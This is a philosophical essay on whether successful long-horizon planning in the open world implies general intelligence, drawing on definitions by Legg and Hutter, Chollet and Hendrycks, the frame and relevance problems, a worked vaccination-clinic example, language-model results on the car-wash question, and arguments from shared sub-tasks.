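# Whether long-horizon planning in the real world already amounts to general intelligence

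## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Long-horizon planning is the skill of reaching distant goals through many steps. General intelligence is competence across most cognitive tasks, or the ability to acquire it. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that successful long-horizon planning in the real world already amounts to general intelligence, because a system that carries out a long plan among people, institutions and physical things has to understand all of them and itself. Others reply that a system can plan very well in one field and be useless elsewhere. A third group holds that long-run success depends less on planning than the other two suppose.

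People ask this because some arguments about AI risk assume general intelligence, while others assume only a system that plans well over long periods. If planning and generality always arrive together, both kinds of argument are about the same systems. Otherwise, a dangerous planner could come before a generally intelligent system.

### A clinic in nine months

*Planning* here means choosing a sequence of actions by working out beforehand what they would lead to. The planner may be a person, a committee or a computer program. Suppose a planner has to open a vaccination clinic in a particular town within nine months. It considers signing a lease in the first week, foresees that the licence may take five months, and asks the landlord for a later start date. That is planning. Answering each phone call as it comes in would not count, even if the clinic opened on time.

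The *horizon* of a plan is how far ahead it reaches, in time or in steps. For the clinic, the horizon is nine months, or perhaps several hundred steps, depending on how finely the steps are divided. The two measures can differ widely. A chess game may run to eighty moves in an hour, while growing an orchard takes few steps over many years.

The planner also needs a *world model*, meaning anything in it that lets it predict how its actions will change its surroundings. This could be a written table of rules, the trained weights of a neural network, or a project manager's sense of how long the county takes to answer letters.

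Chess is a *closed domain* because its rules settle in advance every position, every move and what each move does. A closed domain can still be very large, and no computer could list all the positions in chess. The town belongs to the *open world*, which has no fixed list of relevant facts, actions or outcomes, so nobody can write down beforehand everything that might matter to the clinic or everything the planner might do about it.

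In *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1994, first presented at a conference in 1988), the political scientist John Mallery described how much the AI programs of the 1980s depended on closed domains. These "expert systems" applied between a few hundred and about 15,000 hand-written rules. They needed all the relevant knowledge in advance, guidance on which rules to try when, and a narrow subject that did not change. Outside that range they failed abruptly, and they could not detect that they had left it. Mallery's example was stock-trading programs, which kept amplifying a price trend because they lacked the common sense to recognize that prices had become unreasonable.

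### Three readings of "general intelligence"

Whether the clinic planner counts as generally intelligent depends on what the term means. The most familiar meaning is breadth, or competence at most of what a mind can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at each. It scores an AI on ten broad abilities, such as general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage, worth ten points each. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human cognition behind most modern IQ tests. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57. Both models have since had successors, so how the abilities are weighted matters more here than the scores.

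Planning is worth one of the test's hundred points. The sample question asks for a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, a friend to meet in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and direct flights on only two of the routes. (The stays add up to sixteen days, so each flight day has to count for both cities, and the traveller goes from Reykjavik to London to Bucharest.) GPT-5 gets the point. But the puzzle is a small closed domain, where the question states nearly everything that matters and nothing unexpected happens during the trip. The clinic planner would depend much more on abilities covered by other parts of the test, such as social science, theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want), and long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero out of ten. A planner that can't remember in month six what the landlord said in month two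 will struggle unless it keeps very good notes.

Giving an ability one point in a hundred is also a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed without trying to reach a verdict on AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and set the pass mark. It reads the definition strictly, so a system needs parity across the whole profile of abilities, and no amount of strength in some makes up for weakness in others. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly treats general intelligence as "coherent sufficiency across multiple cognitive domains". On this strict reading, the claim about planning is false for a fairly uninteresting reason. A system could open clinics in every town in the country and still fall short because it cannot keep a musical beat, an ability that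 is also worth one point.

A looser version of the breadth reading is fairer to the claim. Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI" framework, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) discusses alongside the Hendrycks definition, separates depth (how well a system performs particular tasks) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). A good long-horizon planner has depth by definition. The dispute is over whether it must also have a fair amount of breadth, which need not include an ability such as rhythm.

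Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did without a list of abilities. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and a shorter companion, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Simple environments therefore dominate the sum. One town, with its landlords and county offices, would take an enormous program to describe, so it contributes almost nothing. An agent earns a high score by doing well in nearly every environment, which fits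 Legg and Hutter's remark that intelligence is "not the ability to deal with one fixed and known environment".

Legg and Hutter's definition sets no limit on the resources an agent can use. They considered adding one and judged the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". Other definitions assume that resources are scarce. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Anyone with nine months to open a clinic has to work under those conditions.

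In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks. He doesn't equate it with skill, because a system given enough data can become skilled at almost any single task. Suppose two planners open identical clinics on the same day. One trained on the records of ten thousand earlier openings, while the other has read a short manual and once ran a bakery. They are equally skilled at this task, but by Chollet's definition the former baker is more intelligent. An observer can therefore infer little about a planner's intelligence from the opened clinic without knowing what knowledge and experience the planner started with.

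### The label "AI-complete"

The idea that some tasks require general intelligence is older than the current debate. A problem is called *AI-complete* if solving it would require solving artificial general intelligence. The term is modeled on "NP-complete", from the theory of computation, which describes a class of problems linked so that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all the others. Mathematicians prove those links, but nobody had proved similar ones for AI when "AI-complete" came into use.

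The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo usually gets credit for coining "AI-complete" in the 1980s, though there is little written evidence for this. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy tried to define the term formally and took the attribution from Wikipedia. In his acknowledgments, Mallery thanks Montalvo for conversations. Erik Mueller used the term in his 1987 dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Daydreaming and Computation*. He wrote that daydreaming was one more AI-complete problem, and that a solution to any one problem in AI would bring solutions to all the others.

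In a paper a year later, Mallery asked what part computers could play in foreign policy, which is a clear case of long-horizon planning in an open world. The programs he reviewed were modest. One represented President Kennedy's beliefs about cause and effect during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 63 rules. Mallery concluded that such models could help researchers describe events and sharpen their theories, but that nobody should let them make policy.

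Much of Mallery's case rested on planning. He relied on a 1985 result by David Chapman about a very general form of planning for several goals at once. It can be impossible to tell whether a plan that achieves all the goals exists, and the work of finding one grows explosively as plans get longer. Opponents who make plans of their own in response make things worse. Governments still manage to plan, if imperfectly, so Mallery inferred that they must mostly be reusing old plans that worked before. If he was right, the people and organizations that carry out long plans are not working them out from first principles, and a machine might not have to either.

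However, the word "AI-complete" appears in a footnote on a different subject, where Mallery wrote that fully solving natural language processing, the handling of human language by computers, would require fully solving AI. Yampolskiy later cited Mallery for including "Foreign Policy" in a list of problems conjectured to be AI-complete, but the footnote doesn't support that. The list also includes "Commonsense Planning", again as a conjecture.

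The 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, fixed the popular meaning of the term "AI-complete". In its entry, which Yampolskiy quotes, an AI-complete problem is one that is "just too hard" and whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence. The entry gave vision and natural language as examples, because all attempts to solve them so far had failed on the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to require. In 2003 the entry still contained the sentence about failed attempts, with only the year updated. An argument from past failures has some force, but it no longer holds once somebody succeeds.

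Machine translation was also on Yampolskiy's list, and the *AI-complete* entry on LessWrong, a forum where many writers on AI safety publish, still gives it as an example. But the dedicated translation programs of the late 2010s already gave usable results and could do nothing else. Usable translation therefore did not need general intelligence, though flawless translation of any text might. Today's large language models also translate routinely, but they are weaker evidence because they are unusually general systems, which also write programs and answer questions about law, so a defender of the label can argue that translation needed that generality.

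Mallery had allowed for this outcome. He applied the label "AI-complete" only to full solutions, and he expected increasingly sophisticated partial solutions to come first. So even if the label is correct for planning, it is very little help in judging how far a system can get without general intelligence, which is most of what people want to know. Opening nine clinics out of ten may be a very different problem from opening all ten. According to the LessWrong entry, people usually use the term to say that a problem looks hard, so the claim that planning requires general intelligence still needs a separate argument.

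### Three claims, and one goal or any goal

Writers on the subject tend to conflate three claims, and have done so since at least Stuart Shapiro's 1992 encyclopedia article, which Yampolskiy quotes. Shapiro wrote that computer vision may need general intelligence to interpret images, and also that interpreting them correctly implies general intelligence. He wrote that knowledge representation and reasoning together could be seen as "both necessary and sufficient for producing general intelligence".

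For planning, the requirement claim is that long-horizon planning in the open world needs general intelligence, because the planner draws on a broad understanding it must already have. The sufficiency claim is that the ability to plan over long horizons is enough for general intelligence, so a builder who got planning right would not need to add anything else to make the system generally intelligent.

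These two claims are logically equivalent, since both imply that every capable long-horizon planner in the open world is generally intelligent. A single *domain-confined planner* that worked there would refute both, such as a system that reliably opened clinics but had no comparable ability outside that work. The claims differ over what an engineer who wants a long-horizon planner has to build. According to the requirement claim, the engineer must first supply broad competence, whereas according to the sufficiency claim, the engineer can work on planning alone and broad competence will come with it.

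The identity claim is that planning and general intelligence are the same thing, so it also implies that anyone generally intelligent can plan over long horizons. A person with wide knowledge and quick judgement who never gets past the third week of any project would refute the identity claim but not the requirement or sufficiency claims.

All three claims also change with the goals the planner can take on. A planner for one fixed goal only has to open this clinic in this town. In the extreme case, it could succeed by following a list of actions that happened to work, without understanding leases or nurses. A planner for any goal has to pursue whatever goal someone gives it, whether that is opening a clinic, running a film festival or merging two companies, so nobody can prepare such a list for it. One definition in Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) explicitly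 includes this ability, describing an intelligent agent as "flexible to changing environments and changing goals".

Under Legg and Hutter's reading of intelligence, the identity claim is almost true by definition for a planner that can take any goal in the open world. Achieving any given goal in a setting nobody has fixed in advance is very nearly what they mean by intelligence, but their formula counts all computable environments and the planner may be good only in ours. The claim is most informative, and most likely to be wrong, when the planner has a single goal or line of work and general intelligence means breadth or the efficient learning of new skills.

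## The case that any fact may bear on a plan

Even a planner with a single goal may need broad knowledge, because nobody can say in advance which facts that goal depends on. This is the main philosophical argument for the requirement claim. In premises, it goes like this:

1. A plan succeeds only if the planner has missed nothing relevant to it.
2. In the open world, any fact may turn out to be relevant.
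3. So a competent planner must be able to draw on anything it knows.
4. Drawing on anything one knows, for whatever purpose comes up, is what general intelligence does.
5. So a competent planner in the open world is generally intelligent.

Several writers contributed parts of this argument, most of them while working on the more practical question of why it is so hard to get a computer to plan an ordinary errand.

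### Getting to the airport and making a phone call

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program that would decide what to do by logical deduction. In his example, a man sitting at his desk wants to get to the airport. The program starts with a few facts: the desk and the car are at home, the home and the airport are in the same county, and the man can walk within the home and drive within the county. It combines these with some general rules about going places and deduces that the man should walk to the car and drive to the airport.

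The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel heard McCarthy present the idea and doubted that the conclusion followed. He pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper, or that the man might do better to cancel the flight. The deduction worked because McCarthy had supplied only the facts it needed.

*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) was partly a reply to Bar-Hillel. It calls an entity intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world, can use that model to answer a wide variety of questions, can get more information when it needs to, and can act on the results. The entity's model has to include an "understanding of its own goals and other mental processes". On this definition, general intelligence is more or less what a planner needs in the open world.

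They then tried to prove that a simple plan would work. The plan was to look up someone's number in the phone book and dial it. The proof failed because none of their premises guaranteed that the caller would still have a telephone after looking up the number. They could add that premise, but every other action would need similar ones. With *n* actions and *m* facts that could change, a programmer might have to write *mn* statements about what stays the same. A clinic plan with 300 actions and 2,000 such facts could require 600,000 statements, nearly all of them trivial, such as "signing the lease does not change the nurse's name". The *frame problem* is the problem of representing what an action leaves unchanged without writing out all these statements.

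The phone call could also fail. The page might be torn out of the phone book, the phone system might be down, or the other person might suddenly have fallen ill. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven such possibilities and said they could go on as long as they liked. McCarthy later used the name *qualification problem* for the difficulty that nobody can list every condition that has to hold for an action to work. He and Hayes had tentatively proposed letting the program conclude that a call *normally* gets through, and withdraw the conclusion if it learned, say, that the phone system was down.

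This remedy works only if the program can detect when a stored fact is a reason to withdraw a conclusion. That is easy when the fact is that the phone system is broken and the plan is to make a phone call, but for most facts it isn't obvious which plans they might ruin.

### Dennett's robots and the relevance problem

Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates the difficulty with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its actions. It is still doing so when the bomb goes off, having just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The last robot, R2D1, has instructions to ignore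 irrelevant implications. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of them to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

R2D1 can tell whether an implication is relevant once it has looked at it, but it has to look at them all. The *relevance problem* is how to find the known facts that bear on a plan without checking every one. Dennett also called this the frame problem, while apologizing to McCarthy and Hayes for stretching their term. Many philosophers have followed him, including Wheeler, whose *Cognition in Context* (2008) defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" manage to be sensitive to what is relevant in a given context. The relevance problem is distinct from McCarthy and Hayes's original problem, because a program could record what stays the same very compactly and still fail to take the bomb into account.

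Better knowledge doesn't solve the relevance problem either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 has the correct probability for every effect of its actions, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to find that number among all the others in time. "A walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff", he wrote, unless it is designed to find the right knowledge at the right moment.

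Dennett's other example is making a sandwich at midnight. This takes more knowledge than most people would guess, such as that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle, and that the turkey travels with the plate. Someone who had been told that the turkey was poisoned would also change the plan. So a person making a sandwich is sensitive to a huge number of facts, almost none of which come to mind. The example supports the second premise well because the plan is so simple.

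The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the most general version of the point in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which contrasts perception with deciding what to believe. He thought modules carry out perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* entry lists nine features he gave for a module, including informational encapsulation, which means that a module can use only a limited store of information. This is why a visual illusion persists after the viewer has measured the lines and knows they are equal. Fodor thought that deciding what to believe is not limited in this way.

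One claim is that belief fixation is *isotropic*, meaning that any belief may bear on any other. A planner deciding whether the clinic's refrigerator will stay cold might have to consider the caretaker's habits. The other is that it is *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how well supported a belief is depends on the whole body of beliefs. If the licence office hasn't replied for six weeks, it may be overworked, it may have lost the application, or it may be preparing a refusal. Which explanation is simplest and most plausible depends on everything else the planner believes about the office, the application and the time of year.

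Plans rest on beliefs about what will happen, so if Fodor was right about belief, both properties carry over to planning. But if finding what is relevant meant surveying every belief, no physical system could do it in time, and people couldn't plan. Fodor concluded that this part of the mind would remain mysterious for the foreseeable future. Since people do plan, they must either find relevant facts without surveying every belief or get by while missing quite a few. I think the evidence below suggests they do both.

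### Pollock on planning and reasoning

The philosopher John Pollock, who built a reasoning program called OSCAR, argued that a planner must work out the consequences of actions for itself. Most planning programs of his time used a format from 1971 called STRIPS, which listed the conditions each action needed, the facts it would make true and the facts it would make false. A human operator worked out these consequences beforehand and typed them in.

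In *Planning Agents*, Pollock called this a kludge and used the example of feeding a cat. The normal plan is to open a can, fill a bowl and put it in front of the cat. This won't work if the cat is chasing a mouse, comatose, or frightened by the dishwasher. The operator also has to decide which consequences to include. Eating makes a cat slightly heavier, which nobody would normally list, but it matters if the cat is balanced on a board about to give way. An operator who knows to include the cat's weight has already solved the planning problem.

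Pollock concluded that a planner has to keep finding things out as it plans. The clinic planner has no reason to ask which electrical circuit serves the back room until it decides to put a refrigerator there, and the answer may then change the decision. Pollock also thought that real plans fail much more often because the planner's beliefs are incomplete than because they are false.

Pollock also had a more technical argument. A planner with several sub-goals usually plans for each one separately and then merges the plans, which is safe only if no step in one plan undoes something that another plan needs. A program with a complete table of consequences can check for such clashes. But in *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, Pollock (1998) pointed out that a planner in a complex environment has to work out the consequences by reasoning, and that this makes the set of clashes at best "recursively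 enumerable". This means that a search will eventually find any clash that exists, but may run forever if there is none, so a planner that required proof that its plans didn't clash might never act.

People get around this by reasoning *defeasibly*: they draw a conclusion and give it up if a good enough reason against it appears. They assume that the lease plan and the refrigerator plan are compatible, watch for conflicts, and revise if they find any. Pollock argued in *Defeasible Reasoning* that probably no sophisticated thinker could manage without such reasoning in a somewhat unpredictable environment.

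This argument separates the open world from closed domains. Pollock accepted that planning programs had found practical uses, but only in narrow, fully prepared fields like those of Mallery's expert systems. The argument also gives good reason to think that an open-world planner needs a way of reasoning that works on any subject. But it doesn't settle how many subjects the planner has to know about, which matters more on the breadth reading of general intelligence.

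### Four models in one clinic plan

Suppose the planner is an AI agent working for a health charity, and it has nine months to open a clinic.

The planner has to start with the lease, because the licence office requires a floor plan with the application. That means it needs premises months before it can treat anyone. The landlord says he can be flexible about the start date, but he may not be if another tenant offers to move in next week. The planner needs a model of an institution to see why the lease comes first, and a model of a person to judge how reliable the landlord's promise is.

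In month three the planner orders a vaccine refrigerator. The charity's purchasing rules require three quotes, and the supplier needs ten weeks. Most routine vaccines have to stay between 2 and 8 °C, and freezing ruins some of them, so the planner has to predict whether the refrigerator will hold that range in a small back room in August, or during a power cut. In month four it starts hiring nurses. They have to give notice to their current employers, and some will be reluctant to do so for a clinic that doesn't have a licence yet.

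The planner also needs a model of itself. In an example from McCarthy and Hayes, dialling the right combination opens a safe, but a person who doesn't know the combination can't use that plan. A planner therefore has to keep track of what it knows as well as what is true. The clinic planner has to know whether it will remember a conversation five months later, whether it may sign contracts or only draft them, and what kinds of mistake it tends to make. If it usually underestimates how long building work takes, it should add time to its estimates.

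Now suppose that in month two the landlord sends a message about the corridor lights, mentioning that the caretaker switches off that circuit every Friday evening to save electricity. The planner files the message under "lighting". In month seven an installer plugs the refrigerator into the nearest socket in the back room, which is on the corridor circuit. The first doses arrive on a Thursday. On Friday evening the caretaker switches off the circuit, and the refrigerator warms up over the weekend. The licence requires the clinic to discard the doses and repeat its final inspection. The next appointment is seven weeks away, so the clinic misses its deadline.

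The failure resulted from a combination of the caretaker's habit, the physics of a refrigerator without power, the inspection rules and the planner's own filing. The planner had no authority to rewire the building, but it could easily have asked for another socket. It already had the fact it needed but didn't make the connection, just as R1 knew about the bomb but didn't connect it with the wagon.

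A planner could also have avoided the loss in this example by following a checklist. Refrigerators full of vaccine have lost power many times before, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises providers to put warning signs on the outlets and circuit breakers that serve them. A planner with that advice on its checklist would not have needed to know anything about caretakers, because somebody else had already found out what was relevant.

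### Where the premises are too strong

The first premise is false as it stands. Plans often succeed even though the planner missed something, because there was time to fix it. As an invented example, suppose a plan has 300 steps, each with an independent 1% chance that the planner has overlooked something that would wreck the plan. A planner that never repairs anything succeeds about 5% of the time. A planner that catches nine out of ten of these problems before they do lasting damage succeeds about 74% of the time, with no better foresight.

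Dennett thought that people rely heavily on repair. He suggested that they rarely trap themselves through their own actions, perhaps less because they plan well than because they remember stories about people who did trap themselves, and check their progress often. But they still have to recall the right story at the right time and recognize trouble when it is coming, so repair reduces the relevance problem without removing it. In the clinic, a check on Saturday would have saved the doses, but only if the planner had seen a reason to make one.

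The second premise is true only in a weaker sense than the argument needs. Any fact probably matters to some plan, but it doesn't follow that any particular plan, or kind of plan, depends on facts from every subject. The plan to open the clinic depends on the caretaker's habits but almost certainly not on the rules of cricket. If the facts that wreck clinic openings mostly fall into a few hundred familiar types, a planner could learn those types and know almost nothing else.

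The fourth premise also doesn't follow from the third, because a planner that can draw on anything it knows may not know very much. A program that knew only about clinics, landlords, nurses and refrigerators, and could connect any fact it knew with any other, would be isotropic in Fodor's sense but still a domain-confined planner. The argument therefore needs another reason to think that a planner's knowledge must be broad. The best one available is that surroundings change, so the next clinic can fail for an unfamiliar kind of reason.

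### Planners that stop searching early

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has spent much of his career arguing that people do well by ignoring most of the available information. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), he and Daniel Goldstein tested a rule called Take The Best for judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The rule goes through clues, such as whether a city is the national capital or has a team in the top football league, in order of reliability. It stops at the first clue that distinguishes the two cities. In computer simulations, it did about as well as multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues.

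If planning works like this, a planner doesn't need to consult everything it knows. It can look at the few things that usually matter, act, and move on to the next decision. This is a serious objection to the third premise, and it fits Mallery's suggestion that governments mostly reuse old plans.

However, the researchers gave Take The Best its list of nine clues. Someone had already decided that football teams might be informative and that the number of letters in the city's name was not worth including. The rule shows how a planner can stop early once it has a good list, but the relevance problem is largely about where the list comes from. A planner working on the fiftieth clinic in a country where little has changed can take the list from the records of the other forty-nine, but one working on the first clinic in a town with an unusual caretaker has to think of the switch for itself. So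 the heuristics reply works well for repeated projects, where it makes a domain-confined planner quite believable, and much less well for new ones.

### Planners made of modules

Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, starts from the same worry about time but gives a different reply. He argues that any mental process with access to all of a person's beliefs would face an unmanageable number of combinations, so the mind must consist largely of modules that each work with limited information. He also thinks Fodor made the problem look harder than it is by comparing individual thought with science, which is a public activity with written records and can take centuries. Steven Pinker makes the same complaint in *So How Does the Mind Work*. A person planning a clinic doesn't have to match what the whole scientific community achieves.

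People do combine ideas from different areas, which is an obvious difficulty for a modular view of the mind. Carruthers answers that language joins the ideas. One module supplies "the toy is in the corner with the long wall", another supplies "the toy is by the blue wall", and the language system merges them into a sentence about a long blue wall. The person then hears this sentence in inner speech, which makes it available to all the modules again. In the clinic, a module for people might supply "the caretaker switches off the corridor on Fridays", and a module for physical things might supply "the refrigerator is on the corridor circuit".

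That explains how the two thoughts could be combined, but it is less clear why the planner would combine these two out of the thousands of pairs that could be put into a sentence. Carruthers proposes two further mechanisms, one that generates suppositions creatively and one that picks the best explanation using principles people already apply when they interpret what others tell them. He presents all this as a sketch of a possible solution, and choosing what to suppose still looks a lot like the relevance problem.

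The philosopher Richard Samuels questioned whether modules are needed. In *The Complexity of Cognition* (2005), he argued that a process can be fast enough without being cut off from most of a person's beliefs, since it could have access to all of them and use a rule for consulting only a few on each occasion. Carruthers later accepted a looser kind of encapsulation, in which most beliefs play no part in any given piece of thinking but no particular belief is permanently out of reach. By then the modular reply was quite close to Gigerenzer's.

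Neither Carruthers nor Samuels offers much support for the view that planning can be narrow. Human minds are generally intelligent even if they are made of modules, and a clinic planner built the same way would need modules for people, institutions, physical things and itself. The modular reply does challenge the idea that general intelligence must be a single all-purpose faculty, but the requirement claim doesn't depend on that idea.

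### Whether language models solve the relevance problem

Large language models avoid R2D1's predicament because they don't keep a list of facts and test each one for relevance. What a model has learned is spread through its weights, and the text in front of it affects which parts of that knowledge influence the next word. The work needed to produce a word doesn't grow with the number of irrelevant facts the model has learned. This largely deals with the problem of speed, but it leaves open whether the right fact influences the output when it is needed.

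In early 2026, a question posted on the social network Mastodon became a popular test of whether AI models notice an unstated fact that a plan depends on. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a user who tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, all of which recommended walking. According to *BrainBench* (2026), most of the 53 models in a larger test by the company Opper AI also recommended walking, even though leading models score close to humans on most older tests of common sense. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports similar answers from Gemini and DeepSeek, and attributes the error to the stated distance, which draws attention away from the unstated requirement.

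*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly each of seven models favoured "walk" over "drive" as the wording and distance in the car-wash question changed. Six favoured walking in every version, and together they got only 9 of 108 prompts right across three similar scenarios. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right.

A planner that understood the problem would recommend driving to the car wash at any distance, because walking leaves the car at home. None of the models worked this way. Asking about a car wash instead of a coffee shop moved each model towards driving by a roughly constant amount, and a short distance moved it back towards walking. Even GPT-OSS-120B seemed to add the two influences together, with weights that happened to give the right answer usually. The models treated the need to bring the car as one consideration among others, when it should have settled the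 matter.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the surrounding instructions can change what a model recommends. It gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 a framework called STAR, which has the model set out the situation, task, action and result. With only those instructions, the model recommended driving in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a follow-up. When the same framework was part of longer prompts of the kind used in a commercial product, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials with one prompt and in none of 20 with another.

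The six successes are also less impressive than they look. In that set of 20 trials, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but five of those seven still did not recommend driving. In those five, the model failed to act on a decisive fact it had stated. This differs from R2D1's failure and is probably worse for a planner, since more knowledge would not fix it.

The car wash is a single trick question, and stronger models have since come out, so the scores are probably out of date. But there is some evidence of the same weakness in more ordinary reasoning about actions. *ProRAC* (2025), which uses a language model to update a description of the world after each action, found errors that closely match the old problems. Sometimes the model changed the state of objects that an action hadn't touched, or missed an action's indirect effects. It also sometimes invented extra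 conditions and then declared a possible action impossible. A clinic planner that made this last error might decide that it couldn't advertise for nurses until the licence arrived.

Language models seem to have made the relevance problem much easier to handle in familiar cases, but these results give no good reason to think they have solved it in unfamiliar ones. The prompt results matter most for long plans, because a planner in its eighth month has accumulated a lot of text, which is closer to the condition where Sonnet 4.6 did badly. A more informative test than the car wash would be to put the landlord's remark about the corridor lights among several hundred other messages, let six simulated months pass, and then ask the model where to plug in the refrigerator.

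## The case that long plans everywhere share the same sub-tasks

The second argument for the claim about planning starts from the overlap between the sub-tasks of different plans. Someone opening the clinic has to find out what the licence office requires, raise money, persuade a landlord and some nurses to cooperate, and leave time for things to go wrong. Someone organizing a film festival has to do much the same with a city council, sponsors, a cinema and a dozen directors. If distant goals mostly break down into the same sub-tasks, a planner that can handle them in one field already has most of what it needs in the others. Because much of its skill would then not be specific to one field, this argument offers a reason, which the argument from relevance did not, why a planner should know about more than its own field.

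Most of the people who developed this argument write about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. They use *instrumental convergence* to mean that very different goals tend to require the same intermediate steps. They usually discuss it as a danger because those steps include gaining money and influence, but it is also relevant to what general intelligence is.

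### Why one method can work on many tasks

The LessWrong user tailcalled argues in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (2022) that general intelligence can exist because tasks share common sub-tasks. The essay starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no algorithm beats another when results are averaged over all possible tasks.

Suppose a test has three yes-or-no questions, so there are eight possible answer keys. Averaged over all eight keys, every way of filling in the test gets 1.5 questions right. Seeing the correct answers to the first two questions doesn't help with the third, because two keys still fit, one with "yes" and one with "no". A student can learn from experience only if some keys are more likely than others.

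The essay's example is an arithmetic test with questions like 2+2 and 3×2. A program that answers correctly scores well if the examiner gives a point for each correct answer, and very badly if the examiner deducts one. Across all possible tasks, those that reward correct answers and those that penalize them cancel out exactly. But people need correct answers much more often than wrong ones, so arithmetic is worth learning in the real world. On this account, a method is generally useful when it solves a sub-task that many real tasks share, and general intelligence consists of such methods.

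In principle a planner could do without them. A rough formula for the ideal planner, adapted from the essay, is:

π* = argmax_π E[u | do(π)]

Here π is a policy, a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and u measures how well things turn out. The planner picks the policy with the highest expected u. To follow the formula exactly, it would have to compare every possible policy and foresee every possible result of each. No clinic could do that, so real planners have to split the problem into manageable parts. The methods for those parts rely on many details of how the world works, so tailcalled thought that general intelligence might be a large collection of small tricks with no simple core.

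A commenter, Logan Zoellner, replied that simplicity, rather than common sub-tasks, makes general intelligence possible. The no-free-lunch theorems apply only to a world without patterns. Ours has them, so an agent that expects simple patterns will do well. Zoellner's example was a system that has to both win at Go and factor large numbers. These tasks share no sub-goals, but Zoellner expected AIXI to do better at the pair than a search through all possible algorithms. AIXI is Hutter's theoretical agent, which gives more weight to simple explanations, much as Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simple environments.

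The reply was that people use basically separate programs for Go and for factoring, as the sub-task account predicts. A program that identified which of the two tasks it faced and then ran the specialist program for it ought to beat AIXI.

The theorems don't apply if either kind of regularity exists, so both writers may be right. Simplicity helps explain how a system can learn a task at all, and common sub-tasks help explain why what it learned helps with the next one. But the reply to Zoellner concedes that where two tasks have little in common, the best system for both may be two specialists and a switch. How far this applies to clinics and film festivals is a factual question that can't be settled by a theorem about averages. The essay also explains only why a general planner is *possible*, and someone who set out to build a clinic planner might still end up with a specialist.

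### Red cars and blue cars

In September 2021, the AI alignment researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a series of debates by online chat, in which Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect a generalist instead. He said that some problems are difficult because they contain many sub-problems, and that an easy way to solve all the sub-problems is to use patterns of thinking that work across them. A training process that searches for something successful will often find such patterns before it finds a separate solution to each sub-problem.

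Yudkowsky compared this with training a system to drive red cars, which would be very hard to do without coming close to a system that can drive blue cars, because the two skills have so much in common. He also pointed out that humans design cars even though their brains have regions for vision and movement but no "Car Design Cortex". Natural selection favoured ancestors who could chip flint handaxes and outwit one another, and people with the same genes later built nuclear power plants. When he and Ngo resumed their debate, he added that the human brain is large but the structure that makes its behaviour coherent is simple, so it can carry over to surroundings that are only weakly similar.

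This is close to the sufficiency claim, since an engineer who trained a system hard enough on long plans would get broad competence without aiming for it. However, Yudkowsky was describing what happens by default. He agreed that someone could in principle build a system that could drive red cars but not blue ones. A planner confined to one domain would therefore refute the sufficiency claim, but it would not refute Yudkowsky's view if building it had taken special effort.

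The comparison also assumes that different plans are as alike as red and blue cars, but some sub-tasks may be common to many plans mostly in name. Negotiating a lease and negotiating a treaty both involve working out what the other side wants, what it will do if talks fail, and which concession to offer first. But the lease negotiator also needs to know local rents, who normally pays for repairs, and what a court will enforce. The treaty negotiator needs to know whether the other country's parliament will ratify the text, how either side could detect cheating, and what to do when no court can make a government comply.

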